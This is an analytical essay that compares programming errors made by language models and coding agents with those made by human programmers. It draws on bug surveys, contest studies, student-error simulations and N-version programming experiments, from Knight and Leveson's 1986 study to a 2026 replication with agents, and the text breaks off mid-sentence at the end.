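The nearest thing to a count of aliasing errors comes from Rust, whose compiler enforces strict rules about shared data. It rejects this code:

```rust
let mut v = vec![1, 2, 3];
let first = &v[0];
v.push(4);
println!("{}", first);
```

Here `first` refers to the first element of `v`. Adding a fourth element may make the program move the collection to another part of memory, and `first` would then point to the old location. Similar code in C++ compiles and may print nonsense.

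Violations of Rust's ownership and lifetime rules accounted for 2,165 of the models' 12,942 Rust compile errors, or 16.7%. This suggests that the models often failed to keep track of which parts of a program may use or change the same data. But the percentage is not a rate of aliasing bugs, because the category also covers other violations, such as using a value after handing it over to another function, and the compiler rejects some code that would have worked. Aliasing bugs in C or C++ would appear in the study only if they caused a crash.

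Gao and colleagues reproduce an aliasing error by GPT-3.5, which another team had asked to generate C programs for testing compilers. The relevant lines, shortened here, are:

```c
short int b = 1;
int *c = &b;
*c = 5;
```

The pointer `c` holds the address of `b`. On most computers `b` takes up two bytes, but the code uses `c` to access it as a four-byte number. The last line therefore overwrites `b` and the two bytes next to it, which may hold other data. A comment in the original listing suggests that `b` was once a four-byte `int`. If so, the model changed the type of `b` without updating `c` to match. The survey lists this as a memory bug.

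GPT-4o also failed to fix a memory bug that didn't involve aliasing. A C program freed the memory holding a string and then used the string in an error message. The program used the same name, `key`, both times, so the mistake was in the order of the steps.

Two newer classifications are more specific. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) has a subcategory for lists that share their contents by accident, as in this example:

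```python
grid = [[0] * 3] * 2
grid[0][0] = 1
print(grid)
```

The first line creates one row and refers to it twice, although it looks as though it creates two rows, so Python prints `[[1, 0, 0], [1, 0, 0]]`. The benchmark places this subcategory under "Assignment", alongside variables used before they have a value, so a total for "Assignment" would not show it separately. *BugPilot* (2025), which generates bugs for training coding agents, puts copying mistakes, accidental sharing and functions that change their inputs in a category of their own.

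If researchers sorted the failures of current agents into categories like these, they could at least estimate how many involve aliasing or mutation. They would still miss the bugs that the tests don't catch. HumanEval's tests check what a function returns, so a version of `next_smallest` that handled repeated values correctly but still rearranged the caller's list would pass all of them.

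## When human and model errors are compared directly, how alike are they?

The student and model figures given so far come from different tasks, which could explain any difference between them. The student data on array boundaries, for example, came from four short C exercises, while the models' out-of-bounds crashes came from contest problems in four languages. A fair comparison requires giving people and models the same tasks and sorting their errors into the same categories. Few studies do this, and most of those compare only the kinds of error, which is the easiest of the three tests to pass.

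### The same functions, written twice

Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) made the largest comparison, in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*. They collected 787,562 Python, Java and C functions from open-source projects and had three models write their own version of each. The models saw the function's first line, which gives its name and parameters, and the accompanying short description. Two of the models were always DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder. The third was GPT-3.5 for Python and Java, and gpt-oss-20b for C.

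The researchers then ran static analysis tools on every version. The table shows the most common warning for each author.

| Language | Human | OpenAI model | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Uses an object's internal data | Never uses a parameter | Never uses a parameter | Never uses a parameter |
| Java | Has too many branches | Prints directly to the console | Has a field that could be constant | Never uses a parameter |
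| C | Has neighbouring parameters that are easy to swap | Same as human | Never uses a parameter | Same as human |

Human and model errors look quite different in Python and Java but more alike in C, where the five most common warnings were the same for people, gpt-oss and Qwen. However, the warning about swapped parameters depends on the function's first line, which the models had copied from the human version. The warnings about unused parameters may also come from the set-up, because the original programmer knew what each parameter was for, while the models had only a brief description.

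Most of these warnings are not bugs in the sense used so far. For example, a function can use another object's internal data and still work correctly. Static analysis is also poor at finding the errors that matter most here. The three tools missed all 41 of Sellik and colleagues' off-by-one errors. We can therefore learn little from the warnings about whether people and models make similar mistakes with aliasing, mutation or loop boundaries.

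A separate security scan of the C code gives more direct evidence about boundary errors, because it looked for possible buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory. The human functions had 29,164 of these warnings, and the models' functions had between 14,231 and 22,454. But the human functions averaged 26 lines, compared with 7 to 15 for the models. Per 1,000 lines, there were about 3.9 warnings for people, 4.1 for Qwen, 5.5 for gpt-oss and 8.5 for DeepSeek, so the models have no advantage once length is taken into account. The scanner only matches suspicious patterns, so some of the flagged lines are probably safe, but the results give no reason to think that these models avoid this typically human error.

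These are fairly old or small models. Improta and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 functions, selected because they tended to attract warnings, and its code triggered at least one warning on about two thirds of them. Newer models evidently still produce such code, but we can't tell from a sample chosen this way whether their mix of errors has become more like that of humans.

### Rejected contest entries

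Programming contests allow a better comparison because hidden tests decide whether each entry is correct. An early study, *Automated Repair of Programs from Large Language Models* (2022), found that bugs in code by OpenAI's Codex overlapped with a catalogue of bugs from human contest entries. This overlap suggested that tools for repairing human code might work on model code too. But two sets of bugs can share categories and still differ greatly in how common each category is.

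*LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compared the proportions of different kinds of error. Medallists from programming olympiads examined, line by line, 125 rejected entries by OpenAI's o3-mini and 125 by human contestants with similar ratings. Without similar ratings, the comparison might only show how weak programmers differ from strong ones.

Compared with people at a similar level of skill, o3-mini made 34 more errors in the logic of the algorithm, where the method itself was wrong, and 25 fewer in the logic of the implementation, where the method was sound but the code did not carry it out. Only the people made mistakes in setting a variable's initial value or in the format of the input or output.

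Many off-by-one errors and forgotten updates would count as implementation errors, so this result suggests they were more typical of people than of the model. Missed edge cases are an exception, since Zheng and colleagues found that every model they tested had trouble identifying and handling unusual cases.

Another difference is due more to the conditions than to the model. The medallists found that more of o3-mini's entries than people's failed on the example inputs printed in the problem, by a margin of 45. Contestants can run their code on those examples before submitting it, but o3-mini couldn't. A coding agent would catch most such failures.

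Later contest studies lack a human group, but they suggest that stronger models also fail more through faulty logic than through careless coding. In *Idea First, Code Later* (2026), wrong answers were the most common type of failure, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro seldom wrote programs that did not compile. Most models failed noticeably less often when given a correct human-written explanation of the solution, which suggests that finding the method was often the hard part. In *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (2026), wrong answers made up 92% of GPT-4o's failures and 70% of Claude's. The newest models are much better at devising algorithms than these, so the excess of flawed algorithms has probably shrunk.

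People and models may also differ in how they look for their mistakes. For *DePro* (2026), two competitive programmers compared how contestants and a model debugged the same code. The contestants tested boundary cases, reasoned backward or rethought their approach, while the model tended to adjust loops and conditions near the failing test. The study was small, but the difference could matter because testing boundaries will catch many off-by-one errors before review, while editing until a particular test passes may leave them in.

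How closely a model's bugs resemble human ones therefore depends on which bugs we examine. People often forget edge cases, but they rarely invent a function and call it. Gao and colleagues describe a survey in which 34 practitioners and researchers found most kinds of model bug easy to identify. The hard ones were misunderstandings, unconfirmed assumptions and omitted edge cases, which Gao and colleagues consider more like developers' own bugs.

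### Bugs made on request

Education researchers have tried a more direct approach by asking models for the bugs that students make. MacNeil and colleagues gave GPT-4 correct C programs that looped over an array and asked it to add off-by-one errors. One prompt gave no further guidance, another listed the four error categories from the student data, and a third also included how often students made each error.

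| Error | Students | GPT-4, no guidance | GPT-4, given categories | GPT-4, given frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads past the end | 64.6% | 20% | 21% | 30% |
| Misses the first element | 20.9% | 13% | 21% | 21% |
| Misses the last element | 7.5% | 0% | 21% | 19% |
| Reads before the start | 6.9% | 19% | 20% | 21% |
| Outside the four categories | 0% | 44% | 8% | 6% |

The remaining few percent were combinations of two errors or cases where GPT-4 did not add a bug.

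Without guidance, only 20% of GPT-4's bugs read past the end of the array, compared with 64.6% of the students'. Part of the gap arises because 44% of GPT-4's bugs fit none of the student categories, but even among those that did fit, only about 40% read past the end. When GPT-4 was given the list of categories, it produced all four in nearly equal numbers, as if it were working through the list.

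Some of the bugs outside the categories changed a result by one without affecting the loop, such as `return count-1`. Others were stranger:

```c
for (int i = 0; i < n--; i++)
```

This loop lowers its own limit every time it checks the condition. If `n` starts at 4, it runs twice instead of four times. A student who wants to visit every element is unlikely to write it.

In a parallel experiment with Java, 68.8% of the bugs that GPT-4 produced without guidance fell outside the 18 kinds of mistake in the student data. That figure exaggerates the difference, because the student data consisted mostly of compilation errors, while many of GPT-4's bugs were logic errors. Still, GPT-4 also wrote `if ()` with no condition, and it is hard to imagine what a student would intend by that.

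*Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* tested newer models against a much larger collection of over 74,000 different student submissions to 37 introductory problems. The researchers asked five models to write programs that compiled but contained exactly one logic error. Two annotators then classified 205 real student programs and 196 by Claude Sonnet 4 without knowing which were which.

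| Main error | Students | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong condition | 24.9% | 46.4% |
| Boundary or edge case | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Misunderstood the problem or the algorithm | 14.6% | 16.8% |
| Misused a built-in method | 9.3% | 5.6% |
| Variable scope | 5.4% | 0% |
| Type of data | 3.9% | 0.5% |
| Infinite loop | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Other | 28.3% | 7.1% |

Claude made boundary errors almost twice as often as students did. It made far fewer of the errors in the last row, such as unsuitable strategies and programs with several faults at once. The paper compares the model to an "idealized novice" whose programs each illustrate one textbook mistake, partly because the researchers had asked for one error per program.

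The annotators thought a person had written 83.7% of Claude's programs. This is limited evidence of similarity because the figure covers only the model's programs, and annotators who answered "human" nearly every time would have produced the same result. The annotators also rated Claude's programs as more plausible on average than real students' programs (4.27 out of 5 compared with 3.78), so they evidently expected student errors to be neater than they are.

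The more capable models did not imitate students better. The researchers counted how many changes it would take to turn each synthetic program into the most similar student program. The average was between 16 and 25 for Claude Sonnet 4, depending on the prompt, and between 81 and 101 for GPT-5. Some of that gap may reflect differences in coding style, because the measure covers the whole program and not only the bug.

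Both studies are weak evidence about the errors that models make by accident, because they measure what a model produces when asked for a typical error. Asking teachers to invent student mistakes would similarly reveal what the teachers expect. A model that plants a bug in a correct program has to identify, in some sense, which line to change, and GPT-4 often added a comment pointing out the bug, which wouldn't happen with an accidental error. So neither GPT-4's odd loops nor Claude's convincing bugs show whether the models' accidental errors resemble human ones.

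### Surprise on the same code

The second test asks whether people and models fail on the same cases. Abdelsalam and colleagues came close to it by comparing how strongly programmers and a model reacted to the same lines of code. For the model, they used perplexity, which measures how unexpected a piece of text is. If *p*₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first token, *p*₂ the probability it gave to the second after seeing the first, and so on for *n* tokens, then

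perplexity = (1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ))^(1/*n*).

Suppose a model gives the three tokens in a line probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. Their product is 0.025, and 1 divided by 0.025 is 40. The line's perplexity is the cube root of 40, about 3.4, which means the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among 3.4 equally likely tokens. The perplexity of a single token is 1 divided by its probability.

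The test material was 72 pairs of short Java programs. In each pair, one program contained an atom of confusion and the other did the same thing more plainly. Qwen2.5-Coder's perplexity was usually higher on the confusing version. In one pair, moving a decrement out of a larger expression and into its own statement reduced the highest perplexity in that part of the code from 555 to 1.

The human data came from an earlier experiment by Bergum and colleagues, in which 24 programmers worked out what such programs do while sensors recorded their brain activity and eye movements. Abdelsalam and colleagues looked for a rise in voltage at the front of the scalp 0.4 to 0.8 seconds after the programmer's eyes reached the relevant code. When people read ordinary text, this rise tends to follow a word that is plausible but unexpected.

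On the confusing programs, the atoms that were least predictable to the model also tended to produce the strongest brain responses. The correlation was 0.47, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means both measures rank the programs in the same order. On the clean versions it was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The contrast between those two figures is less clear than it looks, because it depends on which part of the program the researchers examined. When they selected regions by peaks in perplexity, the correlation was 0.37 in the confusing programs and 0.31 in the clean ones. This method also missed 26 of the 72 known atoms, so some code that experiments have shown to confuse people did not produce a peak in the model's perplexity.

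The 0.47 figure doesn't measure how often programmers or the model were wrong, because surprise is different from error. A programmer may pause at `V1 = V2++` and still work out the right answer. A model may give the same line a low probability because few people write it that way, and still correctly predict its result.

Misconceptions may even make people less surprised by errors. Someone who believes that `range(n)` runs from 1 to *n* sees nothing odd in the faulty factorial loop from the first section. The loop could also get a low surprise score from a model, since `for i in range(n)` is among the most common lines in Python. Reviewers are most likely to pass over errors that look normal, and a measure of surprise will tend to miss those same errors.

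Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026), in *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, provide some evidence that perplexity is a poor predictor of when models fail. They asked six models to tidy up working Python programs without changing their behavior, then ran tests to see which programs the models had broken. A score of how hard code is for people to understand predicted the breakages better than the models' own perplexity. Programs that scored as easy to understand had a 15% to 30% lower risk of being broken.

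That is also modest evidence that people and models have trouble with the same code. It is indirect because no people took part and long, tangled functions are likely to cause problems for anyone. Two of the researchers work for CodeScene, which sells the scoring tool.

A proper version of the second test would count shared wrong answers, much as the Launch Interceptor experiments counted the shared failures of separately written programs. The atoms of confusion would suit it, but leading models might make too few mistakes on programs that short, so the test would probably need longer ones.

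### The same wrong answer

The clearest data on shared wrong answers come from school subjects. Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, collected 3,202 four-option multiple-choice questions in mathematics, biology, physics, social science, reading and the humanities, each answered by at least 50 students. They gave the questions to Llama and Qwen models of various sizes and examined which wrong answers the models chose.

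| Model | Wrong answers | Chose the students' most common wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5b | 1,781 | 51.6% |
| Llama 1b | 1,887 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 7b | 794 | 56.5% |
| Llama 70b | 747 | 54.2% |
| Qwen 72b | 435 | 59.3% |

A model choosing at random among the three wrong options would pick the students' most common wrong answer a third of the time, so these models shared some of the students' tendencies. The result depends on how the researchers obtained the answers, though. For the results in the table, the models saw all four options and picked a letter. When Liu and colleagues instead calculated how likely each option's text was to follow the question, the match fell to between 39% and 44%.

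The 59.3% isn't the chance that a model and a student make the same mistake, because students don't all choose the most common wrong answer. In an example from the paper, 30% of students choose one wrong option, 20% another and 15% the third, so only 46% of the students who are wrong choose the most common one. If every question had this split, then when Qwen 72b and a randomly chosen student were both wrong, they would give the same answer about 39% of the time. Picking a wrong option at random would match the student 33% of the time.

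The table also shows that the largest Qwen model's errors were slightly more student-like than the smallest model's, but it made far fewer errors overall. It chose the wrong answer most popular with students on about 258 questions, compared with about 919 for the smallest model. A more accurate model can therefore share fewer errors with people in total, even if a larger proportion of its errors match theirs.

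None of the questions was about programming. The leading models correctly answered all 60 of Yeltekin and Bauer's questions on Python misconceptions, so although those questions would be the obvious way to extend the test, they provide no wrong answers from these models to compare.

For code, the best evidence comes from bugs that have been fixed, because researchers know both the faulty line and its correction. They can give a model the code preceding that line and see which version it writes. *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs* (Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) did this with bugs confined to a single statement. The error in Gson, where `<` should have been `<=`, is a bug of this kind. Codex and similar models avoided some of the bugs, but they were up to twice as likely to reproduce the exact bug as the exact correction.

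*LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o, and found that they wrote correct and faulty completions about equally often at places where programmers had once introduced a bug. Of the faulty completions, 44.44% were identical to the original human bug.

This result passes the third test more convincingly than the other evidence here, since the model and the programmer wrote the same wrong code in the same place. But the researchers chose places where a person had already made a mistake, so the figure doesn't measure how often people and models would make the same mistake in ordinary work. There may also be only a few plausible ways to get a short statement wrong, so some matches could occur by chance. The models completed code without running it, while a current agent could test the result and revise it.

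### Why a model would repeat a human bug

The usual explanation is that the training data contains human bugs. If a piece of code appears there 200 times with a bug and 100 times corrected, a model that reproduced those frequencies would write the bug two times in three. Buggy versions can outnumber corrected ones because people copy code before anyone finds the bug, and fixing the original doesn't fix the copies. Gao and colleagues likewise trace many model bugs to public sources such as GitHub and Stack Overflow.

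The exact copies fit this explanation well, but a model might also make the same mistake as a person without having seen it, because some code is easy to get wrong. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* gives this idea some support. GPT-4's accuracy was 12.27% at places where programmers had introduced bugs and 29.85% on ordinary completions. Code that is hard for everyone would lower its accuracy at those places, but so would memorised bugs.

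One way to separate the explanations is to test a model on bugs that people wrote after its training ended. If the model still reproduced them, it could not have copied them directly. Zheng and colleagues limited copying by collecting contest problems as the contests took place, and they found clear differences between o3-mini's errors and people's. This hints that models might not reproduce the newer bugs. But o3-mini reasoned at length before answering, while the completion models did not, and that could also explain why its errors differed from people's.

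If training data is the main cause, models should resemble some programmers more than others. MacNeil and colleagues point out that people usually debug code before they publish it, so the errors students make along the way are probably rare in the training data. The bugs that remain are mostly those that the author, the tests and any reviewers failed to catch. Rewarding models for passing tests should further increase the share of their errors that are subtle.

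This would make the overlap more troubling than its size suggests, because the human bugs a model is most likely to repeat would be ones that people had already missed once. It is still only a prediction, because the researchers compared the models' bugs with old human ones but did not ask anyone to review the code.

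## When people and coding agents implement the same specification, do they fail on the same inputs?

The studies of copied bugs looked only at places where a person had already made a mistake. To learn how often separate authors fail on the same inputs, we need programs they wrote independently from one specification, and a large set of inputs to run them all on.

Researchers began collecting this kind of data in the 1980s because of N-version programming, which runs several separately written programs for one specification and takes the majority output. The method is expensive and works well only if the programs rarely fail together, so both its supporters and its critics had good reason to count co-failures, the inputs on which two or more programs fail.

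### How many joint failures to expect

Suppose one party errs on a proportion *p*₁ of cases and another on a proportion *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors is *r*. Then both err on a proportion

*p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the excess. In the tracing example from the first section, a person and a model each got 20 of 100 questions wrong, and both missed 12 of the same questions. The formula becomes 0.12 = 0.04 + 0.16*r*, so *r* is 0.5.

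In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) apply this formula to AI models that judge the same claims. They note that the rate at which both parties err cannot exceed the smaller of their two error rates. If one party errs 10% of the time and the other 5%, independent errors would coincide on 0.5% of cases, but the true figure could be as high as 5%. We can therefore infer fairly little about how often two parties fail together from their accuracy alone.

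The formula measures the overlap but doesn't explain it. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) offered an explanation that doesn't require anyone to share a misconception. They imagined a population of programmers and defined θ(*x*) as the proportion who would write a program that fails on input *x*. This is now usually called the difficulty function.

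If we pick two programmers at random and they work separately, the chance that both fail on *x* is θ(*x*)². Averaging over all the inputs gives

joint failure rate = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

A variance can't be negative, so the two programs will fail together at least as often as independence predicts. They match that prediction only if every input is equally hard, which is very unlikely for any interesting program. Their failures will therefore be correlated even if the programmers never communicate.

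Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs developed in different ways. The same mathematics applies to two different populations of authors, such as people and models. With difficulty functions θ_A and θ_B,

joint failure rate = (mean of θ_A)(mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one population tend to be hard for the other. If each population finds the other's hard inputs easy, the covariance is negative and the pair does better than independence predicts. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* considers a negative covariance unlikely, but calls Eckhardt and Lee's result for a single population the worst case.

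Individual faults can be negatively correlated. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes faults in two separately written programs for shutting down a nuclear reactor. One program's fault always produced a 1 where the answer was 0, and the other's always produced a 0 where the answer was 1, so the two could never be wrong on the same input.

### The same mathematics for a reviewer

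A reviewer can be the second party. The figures below are invented. They divide a model's functions into ordinary ones and hard ones.

| Kind of function | Share of functions | Model makes an error | Reviewer would miss an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 2% | 10% |
| Hard | 10% | 30% | 60% |

On average, the model makes an error in 4.8% of functions, and the reviewer would miss an error in 15% of them. If the two were independent, 0.72% of functions (0.048 × 0.15) would contain undetected errors.

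Among 1,000 functions, the 900 ordinary ones contain 18 errors, of which the reviewer misses 1.8 on average. The 100 hard ones contain 30 errors, of which the reviewer misses 18. The reviewer therefore misses 19.8 of the model's 48 errors, or 41% rather than 15%. The true rate of undetected errors is 1.98% of functions, nearly three times the prediction.

In this example, the reviewer and the model need not share any misconception. Within each kind of function, the model's errors and the reviewer's lapses are unrelated, but both do badly on the same tenth of the code. The correlation is still low, at about 0.17, so a small *r* is not very reassuring when errors are rare.

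A reviewer with the same average miss rate could do much better by reading the hard functions closely and skimming the rest. Suppose this reviewer would miss 6% of errors in the hard functions and 16% in the ordinary ones. The average is still 15%, but undetected errors fall to 0.47% of functions, below the 0.72% that independence predicts, because the covariance is now negative.

### The 1986 experiment

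The best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students at two American universities to write the same Pascal program for a simplified missile defence system. The program receives up to 100 radar points and checks 15 conditions, such as whether any three consecutive points are too spread out to fit inside a circle of a given size. It combines the results to decide whether to launch an interceptor.

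The students wrote their programs separately. Each student received 15 worked examples, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a reference program. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 true-or-false outputs differed from the reference.

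Six of the programs never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that there would have been about 127 such inputs if the programs had failed independently.

| Programs failing on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
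| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

Bad habits learned at one university can't be the main explanation for the shared faults, because in the preliminary analysis every one of them turned up at both universities. Experience didn't reliably prevent them either. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a program with several faults that also appeared in others.

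### Same mistake, different failures

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs and described four kinds in detail. One was a wrong array index:

```pascal
sam3pts(x[i], y[i], x[j], y[i], x[k], y[k]);
```

The fourth value should be `y[j]`. This is almost certainly a slip, since the other five values in the line are correct. Several students used a wrong index somewhere, but Knight and Leveson classify these faults as uncorrelated. The students made the same kind of error but did not fail on the same cases.

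Another fault was closer to a misconception. Four students compared the cosines of two angles when the task called for comparing the angles themselves. In exact arithmetic this makes no difference for angles between 0 and 180 degrees. But the specification required comparisons to six significant digits, and cosines barely change near 180 degrees. An angle of 3.14109 radians is smaller than 180 degrees, which is 3.14159 radians, but to six digits both have a cosine of −1.00000, so a program that compares cosines treats them as equal.

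These four students held the same false belief, which caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of their programs but made two or more programs fail on the same input only eight times. A shared misconception doesn't necessarily lead to shared failures, because the rest of each program also affects when a fault shows.

A third fault had the opposite result. More than one student tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for an angle of 0 degrees, and forgot that 180 degrees also gives a straight line. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did.

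Brilliant, Knight and Leveson later traced the failures to their causes in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (1990). In some cases, students had made equivalent logical errors. In others, apparently different errors produced correlated failures because certain inputs cause trouble in several parts of the solution. Two programmers can therefore fail on the same input without having made the same mistake, as we would expect from Eckhardt and Lee's model.

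Knight and Leveson suggested that shared faults might reflect hard parts of the problem or "typical human misconceptions". Compilers and tests might catch random slips more easily than these shared faults, which would make the errors that survive testing more alike.

### What the critics said

Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the programs had been written casually and tested too little. They reported that identical faults were rare in their own experiments, which used a stricter development process.

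*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* argues that the critics should have counted how often programs fail on the same inputs, because a vote compares outputs. It adds that the critics had published no test of this. A later NASA experiment, with 20 programs and a process much like the one the critics recommended, also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently.

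I think Knight and Leveson had the stronger argument, but they did not conclude, as people often say they did, that N-version programming is useless. By their own figures, a vote among three programs reduced the average failure rate from 700 in a million to 40 in a million. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have fallen to about one in a million.

Two other objections are more relevant to a comparison with models.

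Bishop reports that incomplete or ambiguous specifications were the main source of shared faults in many of the early experiments. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* describes 20 programs in which only two of the shared faults were hard to find, and ambiguities in the specification caused both. Programmers can share such faults without sharing a misconception. Knight and Leveson, however, thought that none of the shared faults in their experiment came from the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug.

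Second, the missile task may exaggerate co-failures. Most of its conditions are true if at least one group of points has some property. If a program misjudges one group, the answer is still "true" when another group has the property. The mistake therefore shows only on inputs where no other group has it, and those inputs are the same for every program.

Bishop calls this error masking. Suppose two programs contain unrelated mistakes that each affect 1% of inputs, and both mistakes are visible only on the same tenth of inputs. Each program then fails on 0.1% of inputs. If these failures were independent, both programs would fail together on one input in a million, but they actually do so on ten in a million. The excess in the 1986 experiment was also about tenfold, though Bishop considers the task possibly a "worst case" for this effect. Masking could explain a good part of the excess, but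 not all of it, since some students did make the same mistakes.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) reviewed the field in *Modelling software design diversity* and concluded that separate versions of a program cannot be assumed to fail independently, but that using them still improves reliability somewhat. Both points were settled by then, though the size of the improvement was still in dispute.

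### Coding agents take the same test

Forty years after the original experiment, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to coding agents. They used 23 models through five agent systems, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and asked each model for three programs, one each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. Most of the other 21 produced no usable program.

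| | Students | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per million inputs | 702 | 387 |
| Most failures by one program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | 127 | 115 |

The agents' programs failed less often on average than those written by people, but this is weak evidence that they were more reliable, because the two experiments used different random inputs and failure rates can depend heavily on the inputs. In Shape of Code's *Impact of input distribution on faults experienced* (2026), clustering the radar points more closely raised the failure rate of some of the agents' programs almost fourfold.

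Ron and colleagues' result clearly rules out independence. The agents' failures are not less correlated than the students', even though the agents had 3.7 times as many co-failures as expected and the students had about ten times as many.

### One mistake, eighteen programs

Ron and colleagues analysed the Python, Rust and Pascal programs separately and found 419 co-failures in each language. Unrelated faults would be unlikely to produce the same number three times. There were only 429 co-failures in total, so any two languages must share at least 409 of them.

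The other published counts fit a pattern in which 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs, and 16 of those programs failed on no others. Two other programs shared ten failures with each other.

The voting results are consistent with this. Of the 17,296 possible trios of the 48 programs, 5,406 include two or more of the 18 programs, and another 46 include both members of the other pair. Voting should go wrong at least once in each of these 5,452 trios, and exactly that many failed in the experiment.

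One family of faults therefore accounts for 98% of the inputs on which agents' programs failed together. But in the students' experiment, most shared failures involved only two or three programs, and several different faults caused them.

The comparison of 3.7 with ten is misleading because the count of 429 includes each input once, whether two programs failed on it or 18. How often a second program fails on the same input as the first is more informative. Given a random failure by one student's program, another student's program chosen at random also fails on that input about 2% of the time. For the agents, the figure is about 15%.

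On this task, the agents were less varied than the students, even though they came from several companies and wrote in three languages. I would be cautious about generalising, because the figure depends almost entirely on a single mistake, and the agents might have shared no mistakes on another task.

### The wrong circle

The 419 inputs involve conditions 9 and 14, which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. This requires finding the smallest circle that contains the points, but Ron and colleagues found that many of the faulty programs calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three points.

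The two circles are the same for some triangles, but they differ for an obtuse triangle. For example, the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 1) all lie within a circle of radius 2 centred on (2, 0), but the circle that passes through all three has a radius of 2.5. If the permitted radius is 2.2, the points fit, but a program that uses the circumcircle will report that they don't.

Ron and colleagues attribute most of the agents' errors to weaknesses in the specification. That seems too generous to the agents here, because the specification clearly asks whether the points can "be contained within or on a circle" and never mentions a circle passing through them. The mistake, which a person could easily make too, looks more like a false belief about geometry, or a familiar formula that the models used without checking that it answered the question.

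A faulty circle calculation does not by itself explain why the Rust programs failed only on conditions 9 and 14. Condition 2 applies the same test to neighbouring points, so a program with that fault should usually fail there too. The programs may have used separate code for condition 2, masking may have hidden the failures, or the circumcircle calculation may be only part of the cause. Even so, programs that fail on exactly the same 419 inputs in a million almost certainly have a common cause.

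The acceptance tests were unlikely to catch it, because a program that fails on 419 inputs in a million will pass 200 random tests about 92% of the time. A reviewer who tried a handful of examples would be even less likely to catch it that way, and would need to notice the geometry instead.

The mistake was common among the agents but not universal. None of the 11 accepted programs from Codex, which ran OpenAI's GPT-5 models, failed on any input. Each combination of model, agent and language produced only one program, so we can't tell whether a model that made the mistake would make it again. Newer models have since replaced most of those in the experiment.

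### What voting gained

If a proportion θ of programs fail on an input, a vote among three random programs fails on it with probability

3θ² − 2θ³.

This is smaller than θ only when θ is below one half. An error that 2% of programs make falls to about 0.1%, while one that 60% make rises to 65%.

Eighteen of the 48 programs (37.5%) made the error behind the 419 failures. The formula predicts that a vote would still be wrong on those inputs about 32% of the time, and the actual figure for the 48 programs is 31%. Voting therefore barely helped with this shared error.

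It helped a lot with the others. Across all the trios, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. The worst trio failed on 419 inputs, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. Ron and colleagues conclude that N-version programming with agents is useful in practice.

Much of this gain came from outvoting the one very bad program. Without it, the average program failed on 173 inputs, and the average trio would have failed on about 123, a modest improvement for running three programs instead of one. The engineers would also have done better to pick one of the 27 programs that never failed, but without a reference program they would have had no easy way to identify them.

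### Twelve models on 224 contest problems

A single task can't show how typical the circle mistake is. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems, in five languages and with three styles of prompt. The models included GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3.2, but none of the largest models of the time. Each model wrote complete programs from a description and could not run them.

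The researchers first discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests. They then ran the rest on about 30 tests per problem and compared the programs in pairs. Failures overlapped significantly more than expected by chance in 66% of pairs on ordinary inputs and in 72% of pairs on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input.

The prediction treats every test within each group as equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee's model implies that when some tests are harder than others, programs' failures will overlap more than predicted, even if the programs were written independently. The 66% and 72% therefore don't measure how often the models made the same mistake. Separating edge cases from ordinary inputs removes some of the differences in difficulty, but probably not all.

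Nogueira and colleagues also simulated voting. A single program passed every test 88% of the time, a group of three 90% of the time, and a group of five 91%. To judge these gains, they compared them with the gain that independent failures would have given:

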